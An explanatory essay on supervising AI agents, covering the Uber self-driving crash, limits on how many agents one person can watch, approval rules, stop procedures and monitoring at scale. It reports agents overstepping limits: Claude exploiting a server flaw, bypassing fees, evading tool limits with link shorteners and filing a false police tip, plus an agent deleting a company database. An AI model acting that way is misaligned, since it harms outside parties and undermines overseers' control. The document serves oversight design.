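Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't signal when the delay began, so the operator, who was Uber's main safeguard in an emergency, had to notice the hazard herself.

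An alert at 1.2 seconds would still have been too late for most people. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Before the 1.2-second mark, the system had already detected something ahead but could not consistently identify it. A display that showed this uncertainty might have given an operator several more seconds, but it would also have flagged a great many harmless objects, and operators might have learned to ignore it.

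The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The takeover studies suggest that some attentive drivers would have been too slow.

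The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also faults Uber for failing to guard against complacency, which it describes as a typical effect of monitoring automation. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The cars had cameras that would have revealed the phone use, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

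About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the same operator took manual control within three seconds. The NTSB's account therefore supports using alerts more than urging operators to pay attention.

It also offers some support for screening by software. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber had switched off so they wouldn't interfere with its self-driving system. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. Without a driver's help, the brakes prevented the collision in 17 versions and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but track tests by a British research centre, Thatcham Research, gave similar results.

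### One person and several agents

The Uber operator had one car to watch. Users can now start several coding agents at once, each on a different task. Robotics researchers have a measure for how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Following Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, it is

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1.

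Suppose a coding agent can work for 12 minutes before it needs its user, who then takes 3 minutes to read its work and give new instructions. While that agent works, the user has time to attend to four others, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can handle) is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

This assumes that the agents never need attention at the same time. If all five do, the second waits three minutes, the third six and the fifth 12. An agent that has stopped to ask a question only loses time while it waits. But if the fifth agent is deleting the wrong files, it can continue for 12 more minutes.

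Even without such a pile-up, irregular timing causes delays. The table is based on a standard queueing model in which agents wait in line for one person. Working and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 12 and three minutes.

| Agents | Share of time the user is busy | Average wait before the user turns to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 min |
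| 2 | 38% | 0.6 min |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 min |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 min |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 min |

Switching between agents also takes time. If the user needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, every interaction takes four minutes and the fan-out falls to four.

Experiments suggest that people perform worse even before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, participants did worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain propose that performance drops once a person is busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the table, a user reaches that threshold with about four agents, although the formula allows five. The threshold is only a rough guide because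 it comes from a different kind of work.

The formula has a more serious weakness for safety. It assumes that the user knows when an agent needs attention, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not ask for any. If an agent goes wrong at a random point in its 12 minutes unattended, it continues for six minutes on average before the user next looks, and longer if the user doesn't recognise the problem then.

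Research on people who supervise several software agents has so far produced more descriptions than measurements. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for agents that browse the web and run code. Users can run several tasks at once, and a status marker on each task shows whether it needs their input. These markers address the case where an agent asks for help. The user tests were qualitative, so they do not establish how many agents a person can supervise safely.

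Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. The developers valued agents for speeding up their work, but kept control of the design and used their own expertise to direct and check the agents. People who work this way need long interactions with each agent, which lowers the fan-out. The study did not count the errors the developers missed.

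### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

At the scale of an AI company, nobody watches most runs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers did not intend. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

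Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

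Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the site's records only after Anthropic's call, because it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

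A stop button would have made no difference, because no one was watching the run. Someone watching might still have let the submission pass, because an agent with this task routinely fills in forms. The submission was harmful only because the site was real and an investigator would read it. According to Anthropic, the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

An earlier set of incidents shows how hard it is to find such cases afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anyone who believed Claude was offline would have read the transcripts as records of a successful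 exercise.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, which staff found only in August while assembling records for the evaluation group METR. Scanning them revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

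Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 153,000 hours, or some 77 years of full-time work. At this scale, software has to do most of the monitoring, and people see only what it selects. Anthropic was able to repeat its search because it had kept the records, and it can also search them for kinds of behaviour nobody thought of the first time. But such a search finds actions only after they have happened.

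After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's new tools blocked all the cases it described. The tools needed to pass this test, but it was fairly easy because the developers knew which cases the tools had to catch.

### What a useful display shows

These studies suggest that when somebody is watching an agent, the screen should show the actions about to happen, their effects, the time left before each one becomes irreversible, and a control that stops them. For the ten-file deletion, the screen might show a stop button beside this message: "Deleting 10 files from Contracts. Two were edited today. Starts in 15 seconds. No backup."

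Each part makes up for a different weakness. A list of pending actions gives the user some warning, which the Uber operator did not get. A description of effects helps someone who has not been following the task and may not know what a command does. It should include side effects, which the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often missed. Showing the time left helps the user decide whether to keep reading or stop the agent first. The stop control should also stop background jobs.

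There is fairly good evidence, at least from cockpits, that better displays help people detect changes. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral Visual Feedback*, compared the usual small mode panel with two displays that pilots could see out of the corner of their eye. With either new display, pilots detected more of the automation's uncommanded changes, responded faster, and did no worse on their other visual tasks. Sklar and Sarter (1999) found a similar benefit from a vibration on the pilot's wrist. Pilots could notice these signals while looking at something else, but a person has to look at a terminal to notice a new line in it.

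Such a signal is useful only if it is rare. If the user's watch buzzes at every file edit, they will soon stop paying attention to it, as they do with repeated approval prompts. A harness could reserve the signal for actions that cannot be undone and for changes of mode, such as when a command moves to the background.

The evidence on understanding is more mixed. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. A software agent recommended one plan, sometimes wrongly. When it also displayed its reasoning and predicted outcomes, people were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. But the clearer interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had no meaningful effect on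 accuracy.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. Mercado and colleagues' participants had two plans to compare and knew that the recommendation might be wrong. A user checking a long record of an agent's work has to find the error before judging it. If so, a display should put the few consequential actions first instead of adding explanations to every step.

None of these experiments tested a display with all four parts, and none measured whether people stopped a harmful action by a software agent in time. A developer could test this by planting a simulated harmful action in ordinary sessions, as Anthropic's vendor did with permission prompts, and recording how many users press stop before the deadline. Users should be busy with other work during the test, because that is when they will need the display.

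When a user has several agents, the order of items on the screen also matters. Most inboxes list the newest item first. Suppose one agent has a question about naming a file and another will send 500 customer emails in two minutes. If the naming question arrived last, it appears at the top, and the user may spend three minutes on it while the emails go out. Sorting by the time left before an action becomes irreversible would put the emails first. The harness can do this only if it has information about each agent's pending actions, and for work on another company's server it can often show only the word "working".

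## Which actions should run one at a time, in view, and wait for a person?

Sorting pending actions by urgency helps only if they are still pending when the user looks. For the most dangerous actions, a harness can apply a stricter rule called forced synchronous, observable execution. Each action runs alone, never in a batch or in the background, and the harness shows it to the user in full and waits for a person before it takes effect. This takes up the user's time, and doing it for every action would remove most of the reason for having an agent, so designers have to choose where to use it.

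### Watch mode and confirmations

OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before significant actions such as submitting an order, and handed the browser to the user when a site needed a password or payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. In the copy of Operator's instructions that Willison reproduces, the confirmation comes just before the final step of a task, so the user reviewed the filled-in order rather than each click that led to it.

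OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes watch mode in ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that July. When the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode switched on for the rest of the task. The agent then paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

A veto window can expire while the user is away, but an agent in watch mode waits for the user to come back. Watch mode can detect whether someone is present but not whether they are paying attention. The Uber operator in Tempe was in her seat but had been looking away from the road. Watch mode also doesn't slow the agent down, so even an attentive user might not see an email until it is being sent, unless the agent has to ask for confirmation first.

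OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should, and it reports the figures in an addendum on a version of Operator built on o3 (OpenAI, 2025), the ChatGPT agent card, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | General confirmation rate | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Operator (May 2025) | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
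| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Differences of a point or two between rows mean little, because the same o3 version of Operator is listed at 94 percent in May and 92.1 percent in the July card. OpenAI also considers the 91 percent an underestimate, since many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agents reliably asked before spending money. But at 98 percent, an agent sends one high-stakes message in 50 without asking, and none of these figures measures how well users answered when they were asked.

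The rates fall short of 100 percent because the model decides when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI puts GPT-5.5's confirmation policy in the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads along with the user's request. A harness could enforce approval for every call to a payment tool, but a browsing agent clicks on pages, and ordinary code can't easily distinguish a click that places an order from one that opens the next page. Microsoft's *Computer use* describes a cruder check that raises a warning when the web address belongs to a sensitive site. The check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it can also raise a warning when the agent is only reading.

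OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and its old help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a cloud browser that keeps working after the user closes the computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser asks by default before visiting a new website. OpenAI also designed it to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as confirming a booking. The instructions do not mention watch mode, which OpenAI warned in 2025 it might revisit.

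The user can now leave, and nobody has to watch the agent between confirmations. People monitor automation badly when they have other work, so losing that oversight may matter little. But the choice of which actions require confirmation becomes more important, and companies choose differently. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a narrower setting that allows low-risk actions and may ask for confirmation of others or refuse them.

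### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more about stopping a system than making it wait. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to intervene, or to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the Singapore Consensus's companion report that overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

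These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

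An agent that tidies a folder or an inbox will usually fall outside both groups. Article 14 sets no limit on how long even a high-risk system may take to stop. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The requirement for a safe state is more demanding, especially if an agent has passed work to an MCP server that may keep going after a request to cancel.

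### When waiting is worth the cost

Neither the product rules nor the law gives a general way to decide which actions should wait. A simple calculation can help. If nobody reviews an action, the expected loss is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do. If a reviewer sees it first, only the errors that the reviewer misses do harm, but every action, right or wrong, incurs the cost of waiting. An action should therefore wait if

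chance of error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm that cannot be undone > cost of waiting.

The harm is the damage left after the best available recovery, plus the effort and expense of recovering. It includes harm to other people, such as customers whose data an agent sends to a stranger. The downsides of waiting include the reviewer's time, the delay and the loss of any good actions the reviewer refuses by mistake.

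Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent wants to delete a client folder that has no backup and would cost $5,000 to recreate. There is a 1 percent chance that the deletion is wrong, and reviewing it costs the user $1. Yan's participants refused 60 percent of unrequested actions when the assistant asked about everything, so we can assume the user would catch a wrong deletion 60 percent of the time. Asking then saves an expected 0.01 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $30, which is more than the $1 cost of review, so the deletion should wait for the user's approval.

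Suppose the delete command moves the folder to a trash folder for 30 days. One wrong deletion in 50 goes unnoticed until it is too late to restore the folder, and restoring it in the other cases costs $5. The expected harm from a wrong deletion falls to about $105 and the value of asking to 63 cents, so the agent can delete the folder without asking. With these error and catch rates, asking is worthwhile only when the expected harm exceeds about $167.

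Asking is less valuable when the reviewer rarely catches mistakes, but the action is no safer. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people refused only about one in 20 of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, asking before the agent deletes the folder that has no backup is worth $2.50, which is still more than the $1 it costs but leaves $47.50 of the original $50 expected loss. The developer should then change the action, for example by adding the trash folder, or not let the agent delete the folder at all.

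### Why asking about everything can protect less

The calculation so far treats each prompt separately, but prompts compete for the same person's attention. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day. Five are consequential, each with a 4 percent chance of being wrong and $2,500 of harm if it is. The other 195 are minor, with a 1 percent chance of error and $40 of harm. Suppose also, for the table, that a person who sees five prompts catches 70 percent of the errors among them, and a person who sees 200 catches 20 percent.

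| What the agent asks about | Prompts per day | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $578 |
| The five consequential actions | 5 | $350 | $228 |
| Everything | 200 | $116 | $462 |

Asking the user about every action leaves twice as much expected harm as asking about five, even before counting the user's time. But if people stayed attentive enough to catch more than about 61 percent of errors across 200 prompts, asking about every action would prevent more harm.

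The share of errors people catch could plausibly fall a lot. Errors make up one in 25 of the consequential prompts but only about one in 93 of all the prompts, and participants in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment missed many more targets when targets were rare. False alarms also make people slower to respond to real alarms. But Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts, though the session was short. A developer can measure the fall by comparing how many planted errors people catch on busy and quiet days.

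We can also estimate what one more prompt costs the others:

attention cost = fall in the chance of catching an error × expected harm already behind prompts.

In the example, if the catch rate declines steadily, it falls by about 0.26 percentage points with each extra prompt. When the first five prompts cover actions with $500 of expected harm, adding a sixth lets through about $1.28 more of that harm because the user is less attentive. If the sixth prompt is for a minor action, it prevents only about 28 cents of harm, so it makes the system less safe even if it takes the user no time.

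Few actions may need to run one at a time, in view, and wait for a person. Anthropic's classifier labeled 0.8 percent of API calls as apparently irreversible. If that rate is typical, asking about only those calls would produce one prompt in every 125 calls.

### Seven kinds of action

Singapore's framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues describe, lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user has set. These triggers are sensible, but a developer still has to turn them into rules. The table gives a default for seven kinds of action that can do lasting harm. Reading local files and editing files under version control can usually run freely, in the background if necessary.

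| Kind of action | Default | What can run without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible deletion | Undo where possible, otherwise approval | Deletions the user can restore, up to a limit |
| Messages and publication to outsiders | Approval | Routine replies to known contacts, after a short veto window |
| Payments and commitments | Approval | Small payments to known recipients, up to a daily total |
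| Permissions, logs and the stop control | Refusal for the agent's own controls, approval for other people's access | Reading the settings |
| Further background or scheduled agents | Approval of the start, with limits and an end date | Read-only helpers that end with the turn |
| Production and shared systems | Approval after a trial run, with undo ready | Work in a separate copy |
| Physical movement | Approval of the task and area, with a separate stop control | Movements within preset limits |

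**Irreversible deletion.** The best protection is to make deletion reversible, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by agents. Ordinary deletions can then run without approval, but emptying the trash or shortening the delay should require it. Relying on the agent to be careful is not enough. GPT-5.5 still failed fairly often on OpenAI's test of avoiding accidental destructive actions, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.4.

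**Messages and publication to outsiders.** Nobody can undo what a recipient has read, so public posts, mass emails and messages to new recipients should wait for approval. The prompt should show the recipients and attachments as well as the text, because even a well-written email leaks information if it goes to the wrong person. For a routine reply to a regular contact, a short veto window may be enough, because the likely harm is small and the sender may notice a mistake just after sending. Web forms belong in this category too, since the false murder tip in Philadelphia was sent through one. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists sharing personal information among the activities that require confirmation.

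**Payments and commitments.** A refund may take days or depend on the recipient's goodwill, and cancelling a contract may carry a penalty. Agents should therefore ask for approval by default, in a prompt that shows the full amount, the recipient and any later charges, such as the $600 a year due when a free trial renews. Small repeat payments can skip approval if software enforces a cap and a list of approved recipients. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a suitable mechanism, which lets administrators limit the parameters an action accepts.

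**Permissions, logs and the stop control.** Changing these may do no damage at first, but it makes later damage harder to prevent, detect or stop. An agent should never be able to widen its own permissions, delete its logs or disable its stop control, even if a user clicks "approve". People should make such changes on a settings page that the agent cannot reach. Sharing a document with a colleague is ordinary work that the user can judge, so the agent can do it with approval. That approval should come first, because revoking access doesn't erase what somebody has already copied. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in every test case that involved editing permissions.

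**Starting another background or scheduled agent** can lead to hundreds of unseen actions from a single approval. So the user should approve the new agent's running time, tools and spending limit as well as its goal. It should have no more permissions than the agent that started it, and stopping that agent should stop both. ChatGPT agent let users repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly, and listed all recurring tasks on one page, where users could pause or delete them. Each run counted towards a monthly allowance (40 on the Plus plan). The allowance was probably meant more to manage demand than to improve safety, but it would also have limited a forgotten daily task.

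When nobody is watching the work, an alert has to reach a person who can act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that pages people who can stop a workload. A page is more useful than a status marker in a window nobody has open, but it arrives only after the monitor has detected something.

A change to a production or shared system can affect people who don't know about the agent. The agent should first make the change in a separate copy and show the approver what changed. The approver should be someone responsible for the live system, who may not be the person who started the agent. The change should also be reversible, because people often miss side effects, as the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment did. The copy and the live system need separate credentials, or an agent working in one can damage the other, as happened at PocketOS.

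A robot's **physical movements** can cause injuries that nobody can undo, but they happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. A person can instead approve the task and the area where the robot may work, while a separate controller limits its speed and force and stops it if somebody comes too close. A veto window works poorly because it requires the kind of constant watching that failed in Tempe. The cost calculation is also less useful because it requires putting a price on an injury.

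### Small actions that add up

An agent might make 300 wrong payments of $20 each. At the earlier error and catch rates, asking about each one is worth only 12 cents, so every payment would pass without review. But the errors probably share one cause, such as a misread invoice, so the payments will tend to be wrong together. Asking once about the whole $6,000 batch is therefore worth $36.

A harness should therefore limit totals as well as individual actions. Once the agent reaches ten deletions or $100 of payments in a day, for example, it should pause and show the user everything done so far. The count has to cover all the user's agents and sessions. Otherwise five agents with a limit of ten each can delete 50 files, and one agent can split a large batch across several sessions.

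A limit on speed gives the user time to react. The highest safe rate is

acceptable loss ÷ (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + stop latency).

If the user can tolerate losing five files and needs 30 seconds in total to interrupt the agent, the agent should delete at most one file every six seconds. A correct job of 600 deletions would then take an hour, so the harness could lift the limit after the user has approved the full list.

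A system can also apply rate limits in response to warning signs. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls and isolating sensitive resources, and uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. A false alarm at the first step delays the task by a few minutes instead of ending it.

### Harmful effects inside a script

A harness that requires approval for a tool named "delete_file" will not detect a script that deletes files through the shell. OpenAI recommends using direct tool calls for writes by default, but a model may not follow that advice. A script's name or purpose also may not reveal what it deletes.

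The rule is more reliable when the resource itself enforces it, whether that is a file store, mail server, database or bank. The developer gives the agent a credential that lets it request a permanent deletion but not complete one. When any program using that credential requests a deletion, the resource holds the request, notifies the user and deletes only after the user approves through a separate login. The rule then applies whether the request comes from a direct call, a loop in a script or a background job on another server.

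This would have protected PocketOS's database even though the agent found a token nobody meant it to use, provided every token the agent could find had the same restriction. Many services don't offer such narrow credentials, but a developer can put a gateway in front of the service that keeps the real credential and forwards only permitted requests. A browsing agent is harder to restrict because it acts through the user's login and can do almost anything the user can. The developer may need to create a separate account with fewer rights for it or ask the user to carry out the final step.

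### When stopping halfway is worse than finishing

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the user presses stop when it has deleted a record from the old database but not yet written it to the new one. Halting immediately would lose the record. The agent may therefore have to complete or undo a few steps to reach the safe state that Article 14 requires.

Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect together or not at all. If the user stops the agent before a transaction commits, the database discards the partial changes. For work across several systems, the developer has to define the groups. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse as a unit.

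A stop command should then do three things:

1. It blocks every new action, including actions by background jobs and helper agents.
2. It finishes or reverses the group in progress, whichever the developer has specified as safe.
3. It reports what the agent completed, what it reversed and what is still running.

The harness should run this procedure without asking the agent to clean up. On difficult tests where agents had to undo their own changes while preserving the user's, GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 for perfect reversion, up from GPT-5.4's 0.18 but still too low for something people rely on in an emergency.

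A user who wants a safe stop may have to wait as long as the longest group takes to finish. If each record is its own group and takes two seconds to move, the wait is at most two seconds. If the developer treats the whole migration as one group, the user may wait an hour or face a long reversal. Groups should be as short as the work allows, and an action that nobody can safely interrupt should wait for approval before it starts. The screen could show "Stopping after this record, 2 seconds" and include a separate control for halting at once when continuing is clearly worse.

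### Protective actions that cannot wait

Waiting for approval can do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a security agent detects what looks like somebody copying customer records through a stolen login. A real theft costs $200 a minute, and the person who can approve a response needs ten minutes to answer. If the alarm is right 90 percent of the time, the expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × 10 × $200 = $1,800. Suspending a legitimate login costs $300, and the approver would catch 60 percent of such mistakes, so asking saves an expected 0.1 × 0.6 × $300 = $18. The agent should therefore suspend the login immediately.

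An agent that needs to stop an account from copying data should suspend the account rather than delete it. Suspension stops the copying just as well, and a person can quickly reverse it. Without asking, an agent should be able to take only a short list of specific, reversible measures, each of which expires unless a person renews it. The agent should notify somebody as soon as it acts, so that the person can review the measure while it is in force.

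Without such limits, a mistaken agent could justify almost anything as protection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, and no one could reverse the launch. If the only protection is irreversible and waiting could also kill people, the calculation does not settle what to do. People with the necessary authority and expertise should set the rules for that situation in advance and be accountable for them.

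### Do fixed lists go out of date?

A critic could object that any list of dangerous actions soon becomes obsolete, because new tools appear that nobody has classified. Agents improve too, so an approval prompt that was useful last year may now waste reviewers' attention. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic tests. As errors become rarer, reviewers may become worse at spotting them, which would make asking them even less useful.

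This is a good argument against lists of tool names. A list of effects should last longer, because a deletion is permanent whether the agent uses a shell command, a browser or some future tool. New tools can require approval until somebody has checked what they do. Developers can also change the rules faster than the model. OpenAI keeps its confirmation policy in the system message partly so that it can update the policy quickly when it finds a problem.

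As agents become more reliable, they should ask for approval less often, but they should continue asking longest about the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. If the chance of error in the earlier example falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, asking about a $500 folder is worth 30 cents instead of $3. That is less than the $1 cost of asking, so the agent can delete the folder without approval. Asking about the $5,000 folder is still worth $3, so the agent should still ask. People may also give a more reliable agent larger budgets and access to more systems, which increases the harm from each remaining error.

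Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. The evidence should come from the same kind of action in the same setting, since 1,000 good email drafts are little evidence that an agent will run database commands reliably. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra does not establish reliability in every setting. The ban on changing logs and stop controls should stay even for an agent with an excellent record, because people need the logs to check whether that record is accurate.
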